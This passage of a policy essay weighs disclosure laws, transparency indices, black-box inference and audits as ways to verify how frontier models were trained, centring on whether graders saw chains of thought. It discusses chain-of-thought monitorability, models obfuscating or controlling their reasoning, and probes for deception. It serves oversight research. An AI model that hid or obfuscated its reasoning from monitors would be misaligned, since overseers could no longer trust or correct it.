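| Computing power | Absent from the training section | Absent from the training section | Partly disclosed: type of chip, not the amount |
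| Post-training | Partly disclosed: reinforcement learning and some of its aims | Partly disclosed: general methods | Partly disclosed: kinds of data |
| What graders saw | Partly disclosed: a statement of confidence | Partly disclosed: one small error | Absent |
| Faults during training | Partly disclosed: a worrying trend without a known cause | Partly disclosed: the same small error | Absent |

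No cell contains an unqualified "disclosed". The entry on Astra's graders comes closest to a statement that graders did not see the chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote in its CoT much better than earlier models could, and that this ability grew over the course of RL. Graders that read the reasoning would be an obvious possible cause, but OpenAI writes that it is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures". The word "significant" allows for a small amount of grading, like the 1.5% of trajectories in the GPT-5.4 Thinking case, and "direct" allows for the indirect pressures that arise when a grader sees only the answer. In September OpenAI was still looking for the cause.

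Published documents could therefore refute the claim about graders if the company admits it is false or contradicts itself, but they can't confirm it because frontier developers do not publish their graders' records.

Readers sometimes catch a contradiction. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached a threshold that depends on whether AI has doubled the company's rate of progress. Mowshowitz objected that the point estimate was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that METR had just estimated that AI research at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the filing American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, and stated there that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models.

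This is a good argument for mandatory publication. Mowshowitz, an outsider, found the weak point by comparing published numbers, and the plainer statement appeared in a document for which a company can be liable if it misleads investors. But the comparison was possible only because the numbers were already public, and for most facts about a training run there are no public numbers to compare.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

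The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company out of 100 on indicators that cover how it built the model, the model itself and what happens after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third and latest edition. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, and the index's researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

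The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford University (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* puts the 2025 average at 41, apparently because of rounding, which is four points above the 2023 average. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

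The researchers added indicators and made several old ones harder, so a company that disclosed as much as the year before could lose points. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two at the bottom. The fall in scores therefore does not mean that every company became more secretive. The models they scored, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are also old by now.

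IBM's result is more informative than the average because it shows that a company can answer nearly everything the researchers ask. But IBM's Granite models are far from the frontier, and a rival would gain less from a description of them than from a description of Astra. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that companies differ mainly because of how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than because of industry-wide incentives. If that is right, scores will continue to range as widely as 14 to 95 while developers decide how much to disclose.

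The index gives credit for a disclosure even though the researchers have no access to the records that would show whether it is true. This limit matters a great deal for training practices, because a mistaken statement about graders would make a company look as transparent as a correct one.

### Two disclosure laws

European law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data on a European Commission form. The duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until later in 2026. In March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues graded five summaries, most of them from open-source developers. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. The Swiss AI project's summary for its Apertus model got top marks throughout. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary, and the researchers suspected them of exploiting the gap in enforcement.

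They also argue that if small open-source teams can fill in the form, a rich company can too. This is a fair answer to complaints about paperwork, but not to the complaint about secrets, because those teams have few to protect.

OpenAI has since published a summary for its flagship. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) carries the date 2 September, the day before the model went on the European market. Some of the answers are precise. The newest data, for example, dates from 6 August 2026, only four weeks before release. Others give away as little as they can:

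- For the amount of data, OpenAI ticked the highest box for every medium, including more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The boxes have no upper limit, so 11 trillion tokens and 100 trillion would look the same.
- The only dataset it named is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.
- Asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rights holders, it ticked neither "yes" nor "no" but "other".
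- Asked for the most relevant domain names it had crawled, it described kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", and named no domain.
- It gave the period of crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, and the summary contains no explanation of the earlier dates.

A novelist who wants to know whether OpenAI copied her books will learn almost nothing from the form, but a safety researcher can learn more. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data for Astra, and graders had mistakenly read some of GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning during its training. Redwood Research, writing about similar errors at Anthropic, warned that if a developer uses an affected model to teach later models how to reason, the later models could partly inherit its obfuscated thinking. This does not show that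 Astra inherited a fault. OpenAI thinks the original error did little harm, and the form has no question about whether the synthetic data included GPT-5.4's chains of thought. The researcher would need the company's records to find out.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers similar ground. A developer of a generative AI system must post a high-level summary of its datasets in twelve categories:

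1. their sources or owners
2. how they serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points
4. the types of data points
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
9. how the developer cleaned or modified them
10. when it collected them
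11. when it first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data

The Act requires only a high-level summary, so a developer can probably comply with answers about as general as those OpenAI gave on the European form. It also lets the developer give the number of data points as a general range. The Act sets no penalty of its own, and xAI has challenged it in court.

Both laws cover what went into a model and were written largely with copyright and privacy in mind. Neither requires a developer to disclose what it rewarded during reinforcement learning or what its graders could read. A developer could complete both forms fully and truthfully without mentioning that its graders had read the model's chains of thought.

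### What OpenAI released in November

In November 2026 OpenAI published two sets of findings that neither law required. In the first, the study of 10 November, it predicted that chains of thought would become harder to monitor. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, and the finding is easier to believe because it weakens the company's own safety argument. But it is a general result about how training affects models, so a reader can't use it to establish what happened in a given training run.

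The second release, on 22 November, contained figures on pre-training that developers normally keep secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which are the models as they stand after pre-training. For a text of *N* tokens, log-perplexity is

−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* lists some of the values, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics consistently. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the right token (the geometric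 mean) rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% at that last milestone.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a limit measured this way and to exceed it only once they meet a safety milestone. He acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. The release counts in favour of developer discretion, since OpenAI gave up a real secret without being ordered to. But it also supported a policy OpenAI was promoting, and a company that chooses what to release will choose figures that help its case.

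Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the release of the scores but points out that companies can't easily compare theirs, because different data and different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) change the results. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Outsiders can't recalculate the scores because the test text is OpenAI's private code.

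Perplexity measures only pre-training, so the new figures contain no information about post-training, where graders are used. For this subject, that is their most important limit. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

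### When developers report their own faults

A related case involving Claude Opus 4 came before the grading errors at Anthropic and OpenAI. The table compares all four cases using Redwood Research's descriptions, including those in its later review of OpenAI's account.

| Model | Share of training affected | How it came to light | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not given | Anthropic and METR clarified what had happened | In a pilot risk report, after release |
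| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | Less than 0.01%, mostly near the end of training | Anthropic noticed a technical error | In the model's system card |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% | Anthropic noticed a technical error after a long time | In a risk update for Mythos, the latest of the three |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | OpenAI built a detection system and ran it on past training | After the training was over |

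With Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to keep the reasoning out of training, whereas the 8% error was an accident. A reader's comment under Redwood's post quotes Anthropic as tracing the error to three areas: operating a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

The two errors in Opus 4.6 best show how far a reader can rely on such reports. The model's system card disclosed an error that had affected less than one episode in ten thousand, but Anthropic had not yet noticed another that was at least 800 times as large. The card was honest but badly misleading, because a reader could reasonably have concluded from it that Anthropic was looking hard for this fault and would report even a tiny instance of it. The second conclusion may well have been right.

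Experts outside the companies also missed such errors. When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for these errors, it applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping optimisation pressure off the chain of thought. Redwood had some evidence for this: OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave, and it had heard that OpenAI staff were working hard on the problem. OpenAI then searched its own training and found that graders had been reading chains of thought there too. Redwood's researchers, who know this subject about as well as anyone outside the laboratories, learned of the error from OpenAI.

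Redwood Research thinks a few person-hours would have been enough to notice the larger Anthropic error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, though it admits that it is speculating about what happened inside the company. It suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. If an error affects 8% of episodes, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one affected episode is above 99.9%. If it affects one episode in ten thousand, the chance is about 1%. A company that discloses no training errors may therefore have had none, may never have looked, or may have looked in a way that could find only large ones.

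A company looks harder for training faults that bear on its own safety argument. Redwood points out that Anthropic did not rely much on reading chains of thought to argue in its risk report that its models were safe, so protecting the chains of thought was not a top priority. OpenAI relies on them more, and built a detector. A fault that doesn't bear on a company's safety argument may go unexamined for years, even if the company is willing to be open about it.

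Disclosure also exposes a company to criticism. Anthropic reported its errors and received a critical essay with "inadequate processes" in its title. A developer that has never checked what its graders read has nothing to report and avoids such criticism. Redwood seems aware of this problem, because it thanks Anthropic for its transparency and encourages it to continue. The admissions show that two leading companies will sometimes publish bad news about their training, but not how much bad news there is. Outsiders know only the number of published faults, which depends on how many faults exist, what share of them the company finds, and what share of those it reports.

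An auditor could estimate what share of its training faults a company publishes by searching the company's past training runs without first seeing its own list of faults. If the auditor finds twenty faults and the company had already published eighteen of them, voluntary disclosure is working well, and the case for publication is much stronger. If the company had published only two, readers have been seeing a small part of the problem. The estimate would be too high if the company and the auditor tend to miss the same subtle faults. A cheaper experiment would give experts the published documents for several training runs, some with faults that the developer has found but not yet announced, and ask them to identify which runs went wrong.

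## What can be inferred from a model without the developer's help

If outsiders could work out how a developer trained a model by studying the finished model, they would have less need of its records. Companies have sometimes argued that testing from the outside is the better method. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper, Kolt and colleagues report this claim in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and call it unsubstantiated. The claim also concerns how a model performs now, whereas the dispute over training practices is about what the developer did earlier. Researchers have recovered some of that history from models alone, with very different error rates for different facts.

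### The amount of computation

For an ordinary language model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens, a simple rule gives the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training:

C ≈ 6*ND*

To predict one token, a model with *N* parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4*N*. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

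*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Anyone can estimate the training compute from these numbers by assuming about six operations per parameter per token: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta reports the same total, though it may have used the same rule.

The developers of the leading closed models publish neither number, so outsiders have to estimate *N* from the model's behaviour. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions about facts of increasing obscurity, such as the founding year of a minor museum. A model cannot deduce such facts, so it has to store them, and storage takes parameters. Li fitted the relation between score and size on 93 models of known size. For models left out of the fit, the predicted size was typically off by a factor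 of about 1.5, but the 90% range runs from a third of the estimate to three times it. The method underestimates the size of models that refuse many questions.

Using this number in the formula is also a problem because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula requires the number of parameters in use, but Li's scores follow the total number more closely.

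*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's size from the probability the model reports for each token it produces and the time it takes to start answering. On open models with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimates were off by about 53% on average, provided the model's internal width had first been estimated accurately. For models with billions of parameters, the method needs more than 200 billion tokens of queries, which would cost more than $200,000 at an illustrative price of a dollar per million tokens. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses only the model's text, but gives a lower bound on size rather than an estimate.

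These methods do not reveal *D*. OpenAI's European summary for Astra lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, with no upper limit, so even an exact value of *N* would give only a minimum for pre-training compute.

The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning (RL). *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds 8*N* operations for every token the model generates in RL, 2*N* to generate it and 6*N* to train on it. If a model of Llama 3.1's size generated 5 trillion tokens in RL, this would add 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, over 40% of the original total. Using AI models as graders takes additional computation, which *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) counts separately.

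Leaving post-training out of an estimate of training computation used to make little difference. Most language models once received about a hundred times more computation in pre-training than in post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Reasoning models changed this from late 2024. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In experiments on very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) put the best share for reinforcement learning at about 20% of total computation for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. Nobody outside the companies knows the share for a frontier model.

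Outsiders can estimate a model's training computation without the formula by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the fraction of the chips' capacity that the developer used. But Epoch AI assumes that this fraction is 15% to 35% in pre-training and 5% to 20% in RL, so an outsider who doesn't know how the developer divided its time between the two can be badly wrong. Outsiders can also compare a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose computation is known. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the methods behind its database of models, uses 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The estimate for GPT-4 has the widest range, with a top almost a thousand times its bottom.

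### Whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference uses a model's confidence to judge whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest test averages the log-probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens and classifies the text as training data if the average is high enough. This test can wrongly flag texts that are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them.

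Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a text picked at random from the training data scores higher than one picked at random from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Early tests of whether a text was in a large language model's training data did little better than guessing. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. Developers train models on an enormous amount of text and use most of it about once, so a single document has little effect. Unseen documents also overlap with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia text also appeared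 in the training data. Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but they had compared older texts from the training data with newer texts from outside it, so a test could do well by telling old writing from new.

The earlier tests might simply have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to compare those trained on a given text with those that were not. Their attack did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary conditions, with one pass through the data. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

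*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence so far. The Allen Institute for AI had published a small model, OLMo 2 1B, along with its training data and the order in which the model saw them. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its pre-training, but inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs. The institute's original model, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as the comparison.

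Training on a document once raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average, and in 85.4% of pairs the inserted document gained more than the other document. The effect is real, but it is a poor basis for accusing a developer of using a given document. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones, or 8.8% with a refined score. If one candidate document in 500 was in the training data, then at the 3.8% rate, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would not have been in it.

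Testing whether a group of documents was in the training data is much easier than testing a single document. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that these tests work on language models only when the tester pools several documents. Banaei and colleagues measured how many matched pairs a tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number depends on what the tester can compare the model with.

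| Model used for comparison | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 at best | Not given |
| A published checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| A model retrained on the same data in a different order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.77 | 13 |

The test also detects papers more reliably when the model was trained on them repeatedly. It caught 79% of papers the model was trained on eight times, at the same 1% false-alarm rate, though this figure is rough because it is based on only about 100 pairs. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained.

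An outsider studying a closed frontier model has nothing listed in the last three rows. Retraining a comparison model would require the developer's data. Ellis and colleagues note that most commercial services now report the probability only of the token the model chose, so a tester can't simply submit a novel and read off the probability the model assigns to each word. Finding fair comparison texts is also hard. In the OLMo experiment, even arXiv papers that the researchers had *not* inserted became more probable, because the model had seen many similar papers. This increase was larger than the additional increase from inserting a paper. A novelist could compare her published chapters with unpublished ones, but if the unpublished chapters are rougher, the test may detect the difference in editing rather than whether the model was trained on the published chapters.

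### Memorised passages and benchmark questions

Extraction gives clearer evidence when it works. A tester supplies the opening of a text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) did this with fourteen books and four commercial models and recovered near-verbatim text. Starting from later chapters recovered passages that the main experiment had missed, so the results are a loose lower bound on what the models had memorised. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, continuing a book usually cost less than a dollar.

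A model is very unlikely to write pages of someone's novel by chance, so a long match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. It doesn't show how the text got there, since a popular book may reach a developer through a licence, a pirate site or thousands of quotations. Failure to extract a text shows very little about whether the model was trained on it, because models differ greatly in how much they memorise. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 and later models had memorised some books about ten times more than the researchers' worst-case estimates. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between which texts they could extract and which membership inference could identify, so a tester should try both methods.

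The same methods apply to contamination, which is the presence of benchmark questions in the training data. Another test uses the order of the questions. A benchmark file lists its questions in an arbitrary order, and a model that was not trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles, the chance of that happening by luck is 1%. This test again requires access to probabilities, and it fails if the developer shuffled the questions before training.

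High scores alone are weak evidence of contamination. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta added the practice questions of two mathematics benchmarks to the end of pre-training. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Although these were not the test questions, the result suggests that a strong model can train on benchmark material without a visible jump in its score.

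### Training on another model's answers

Developers often train one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), which is called distillation. It can break a company's terms of service and pass the teacher's faults on to the student.

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that student models, which are trained on a teacher model's outputs, copy the teacher's grammatical patterns, meaning its typical sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. These patterns are better clues to the teacher's identity than shared phrases, which were unreliable. The method picks the most likely teacher from a fixed list, so it can't identify one that isn't on the list.

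A comparison model helps detect distillation, as it does with membership inference. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the student with the same model before distillation, so that the tester can separate what the teacher added from what was already there. The researchers applied this to real cases, including six models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model. Those students started from published base models, but outsiders don't have the earlier version of a closed model to compare against.

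Li tests whether two models are related by comparing their mistakes. If both repeatedly give the same wrong opening year for obscure museums, they probably have a common origin, whereas unrelated models may both give the right year. The test needs only the models' answers, and it can distinguish models that share weights from models that a company retrained from scratch. Li also cites a method that detects distillation in mixture-of-experts models with more than 94% accuracy.

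For safety, knowing that one model was trained on another's outputs is often less useful than knowing what those outputs contained. OpenAI has disclosed that some of Astra's training data came from GPT-5.4. A test that confirmed this would not show whether the data included any chains of thought.

### What leaves no trace

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, can't examine the parts of a system separately, and may be misled if the developer has tuned the model to pass known tests. Models' explanations of their own decisions are often unfaithful, and finding a failure this way reveals little about its cause. White-box access helps with several of these problems. Casper and colleagues classify training data, code, methods and internal test results separately as "outside-the-box" access,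 because an auditor can have every weight of a model and still not know how the developer made it.

Some newer results make black-box testing look stronger than it did in 2024. Outsiders can estimate a hidden model's size to within a factor of about three and extract long stretches of books from commercial products. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum every audit needs, partly because queries are easy to repeat and show how the system behaves in practice. These are good reasons to keep doing such tests, but on questions about how a model was trained, the OLMo experiment supports Casper and colleagues. The researchers had the weights, the full training data and a nearly perfect comparison model, yet could identify few individual documents. Their tests used only the model's probabilities, so methods that read its internal activity may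 do better.

A tester can identify a fact about training from the model alone only if it changed the weights, and only if other causes would not have changed them in much the same way. A book that appeared many times in the training data meets both conditions. So may a teacher model's peculiar errors, or an objective that trainers hid in a model for auditors to find. The information available to a grader may meet neither. Suppose a grader sees the chain of thought *c* but gives every attempt the score it would have given from the answer *y* alone, so that *r*(*c*, *y*) = *r*(*y*). With the same random choices, training then produces the same weights as it would if the grader had never seen *c*. The statement that "automated graders did not see the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning" is false of the first run and true of the second, but nobody can tell which run produced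 the model by testing it. The GPT-5.4 case may have been close to this, since OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the scores.

A model might learn to write tamer reasoning if the grader reacted to its reasoning, but it would also do so if it had stopped misbehaving. Training on answers alone can lead to obfuscation too. Ordinary users also see only summaries of the reasoning. In September, OpenAI was still looking for the cause of Astra's growing control over its chain of thought, even with all its records. Outputs therefore can't confirm the claim about graders. At most, they can raise enough doubt about it for someone to ask for the logs.

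An ignored warning is even harder to detect. If a manager lets a run continue after an alarm, the weights are the same as if there had been no alarm. The evidence is in messages, meeting notes and people's memories.

A version of the OLMo experiment could show how much outsiders can learn about graders. A developer would take one checkpoint and continue its RL twice, with the same tasks and random seeds, but let the grader read the chain of thought in only one run. It could repeat this for many pairs, with exposure at 1.5% and 8% of attempts, as in the known errors, and at much higher rates. Researchers with ordinary access would then try to identify the model from each pair whose grader had read the chain of thought. If they were usually right at the low rates, developers could keep more of their records private while the public could still find out about such exposure. If they failed even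 with the full reasoning and the weights, checking a developer's claim about what the grader read would depend on the records.

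## How an auditor tests a claim about training

Supporters of mandatory audit think an expert with a company's records could settle most disputes about how it trained a model. Some defenders of developer discretion reply that the methods are not ready, and some supporters of state control expect auditors to reassure the public without finding much. To measure how well auditing works in practice, researchers have begun planting faults and counting how often auditors find them.

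### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues differ in what the auditor may examine and what they must take on trust. The costs in the table are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, its chains of thought, the company's written statements about training | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents |
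| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems, samples of training logs, parts of the training data, decision records, staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, the training data, detailed logs, all relevant staff and decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs |
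| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

For the claim about graders, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. At AAL-1, the auditor would get the model and the company's written statement that graders did not see the reasoning, but the model's behaviour can't confirm that statement. At AAL-2, the auditor would get samples of the training logs and could look at what the graders received.

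Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it gives better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They concede that some other professions would not call it an audit. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, since at that level the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. They suggest roughly defining this group as companies that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. Higher levels cost more, and make most sense where a mistaken audit would do great harm or the company has strong reasons to cut corners. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, if heavy investment began soon.

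### Reading the code

An auditor first has to establish what the claim covers. "Automated graders did not see the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning" could refer to one run or to every run that contributed to the released model. "Graders" might or might not include a filter that discards some attempts before training. "Chain of thought" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research thinks that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their output, and sometimes think in the output, which graders are supposed to read.

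Companies can get the scope of their own claims wrong. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic amended it to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

The auditor then reads the training configuration, which lists the tasks in a run and the grader for each, and the reward code, which assembles the text the grader receives. If the code attaches the reasoning to the answer before calling the grader, and the run used that code, the claim is false. Confirming the claim takes much more work, because a large run combines tasks that many teams built separately. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's larger error arose because any team could expose the reasoning in its own tasks and nobody was directly responsible for checking all of them. The auditor must also establish that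 the code they read is the code that ran. Engineers may change it during a long run, so the auditor has to match each version to the dates in the logs.

### How many tasks to sample

A frontier run produces far more logs than anyone can read, so the auditor takes a sample. If a share *p* of the training tasks is faulty and the auditor examines *n* tasks picked at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty task is

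1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.5% of tasks are faulty and the auditor examines 300, the chance that all 300 are sound is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. A faulty run can therefore produce a clean sample, but a higher fault rate makes this less likely. If 1% of tasks were faulty, a sample of 300 would be clean only about 5% of the time, so after a clean sample the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. In a run of ten million tasks, that could still mean almost 100,000 faulty ones.

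The known errors show how much the rate matters. The table treats each as if it had been scattered evenly through training.

| Share of training affected | Case | Chance that 300 random samples include a fault | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Anthropic's larger error | Almost 100% | 36 |
| 1.5% | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99% | 199 |
| 0.5% | The example above | 78% | 598 |
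| 0.01% | Upper limit for Anthropic's smaller error | 3% | About 30,000 |

Real faults cluster, which makes them easier for an auditor to find. Anthropic's larger error was confined to three areas of work. An auditor who samples every group of tasks separately will find a fault that affects all of one group, however small the group is. The smaller error was concentrated near the end of training. If all of it fell within the last 1% of the run, it could have affected up to 1% of the attempts in that period. At that rate, 300 samples from the period would have caught it about 95% of the time. Redwood Research suggests checking such influential stages especially closely.

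The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer misses one in five, the chance of success in the first example falls from 78% to 70%. A reviewer who doesn't know that graders aren't supposed to see the reasoning may miss all of them.

The formula assumes that every task has the same chance of selection, so it doesn't work if the developer picks the sample. A developer that knows which 0.5% of its tasks are faulty can hand over 300 or even 3,000 sound ones, and the auditor will have no chance of finding a fault. An honest developer can also bias the sample, for example by exporting logs from its best-maintained tasks because those are the easiest to export. The auditor should therefore ask for a complete list of tasks first and then choose from it at random.

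The list may be incomplete. If it omits a tenth of the run, a clean sample is no evidence about that tenth. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors look for gaps through compute accounting, which means tracking how the company used its computing power and checking whether the work it disclosed explains the total. They also want protected channels through which employees can report missing records. They would let auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. But they reserve the most thorough safeguards against selective disclosure for the highest levels of assurance, so a developer that steers the sample could mislead an AAL-2 auditor.

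### Did the exposure change the model?

Redwood Research proposes a test that needs much less reading. The auditor picks attempts at random, changes only the chain of thought in each, and reruns the grader. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reasoning is reaching the grader. A program could do this for a very large number of attempts.

The test can miss a grader that receives the reasoning and ignores it, so the auditor still has to read the code. It can also miss a weak effect. OpenAI found that graders that saw the reasoning agreed with "blind" graders, which did not, about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. Redwood Research points out that two blind graders might disagree 3% of the time, which would be enough to hide a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning. Redwood would rather know the average difference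 in score, compared with the normal spread of scores during training.

An auditor can compare checkpoints from before and after the affected stage to see whether the model's reasoning became less informative. OpenAI has released data and code for its monitorability tests, so an auditor could run many of them on both checkpoints, though some depend on private data. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the frontier scales of the time did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, so a sharp drop between the two checkpoints would need an explanation. A steady score is weaker evidence than a drop, because a change that affects only a few responses may barely move the average.

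Retraining a small part of the run is the best way to establish whether a fault in training changed the model. The auditor starts from a checkpoint saved before the fault, repeats the training with the reasoning hidden from the grader, and compares the two models. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability score unaffected, but did not do it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also cited experiments in which reasoning was deliberately graded. All but one of these exposed more samples to the grader than the accident had for any released model. Redwood Research found the experiments compelling for the properties OpenAI had measured. It was less sure about other properties, such as how often a model mentions misaligned aims, which might change after much less training. An independent auditor could choose which properties to measure.

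White-box access lets the auditor look for signs that a model is keeping something out of its reasoning. For example, a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, might indicate deception even when the text looks innocent. But a probe cannot recover the text that a grader received months earlier.

Interviews help explain what the records mean. With Claude Opus 4, an auditor could have learned from the code that graders saw the reasoning, but not that Anthropic had never clearly decided whether they should. An auditor can also ask several engineers separately who checks new tasks for exposed reasoning. If each names a different team, probably nobody checks them.

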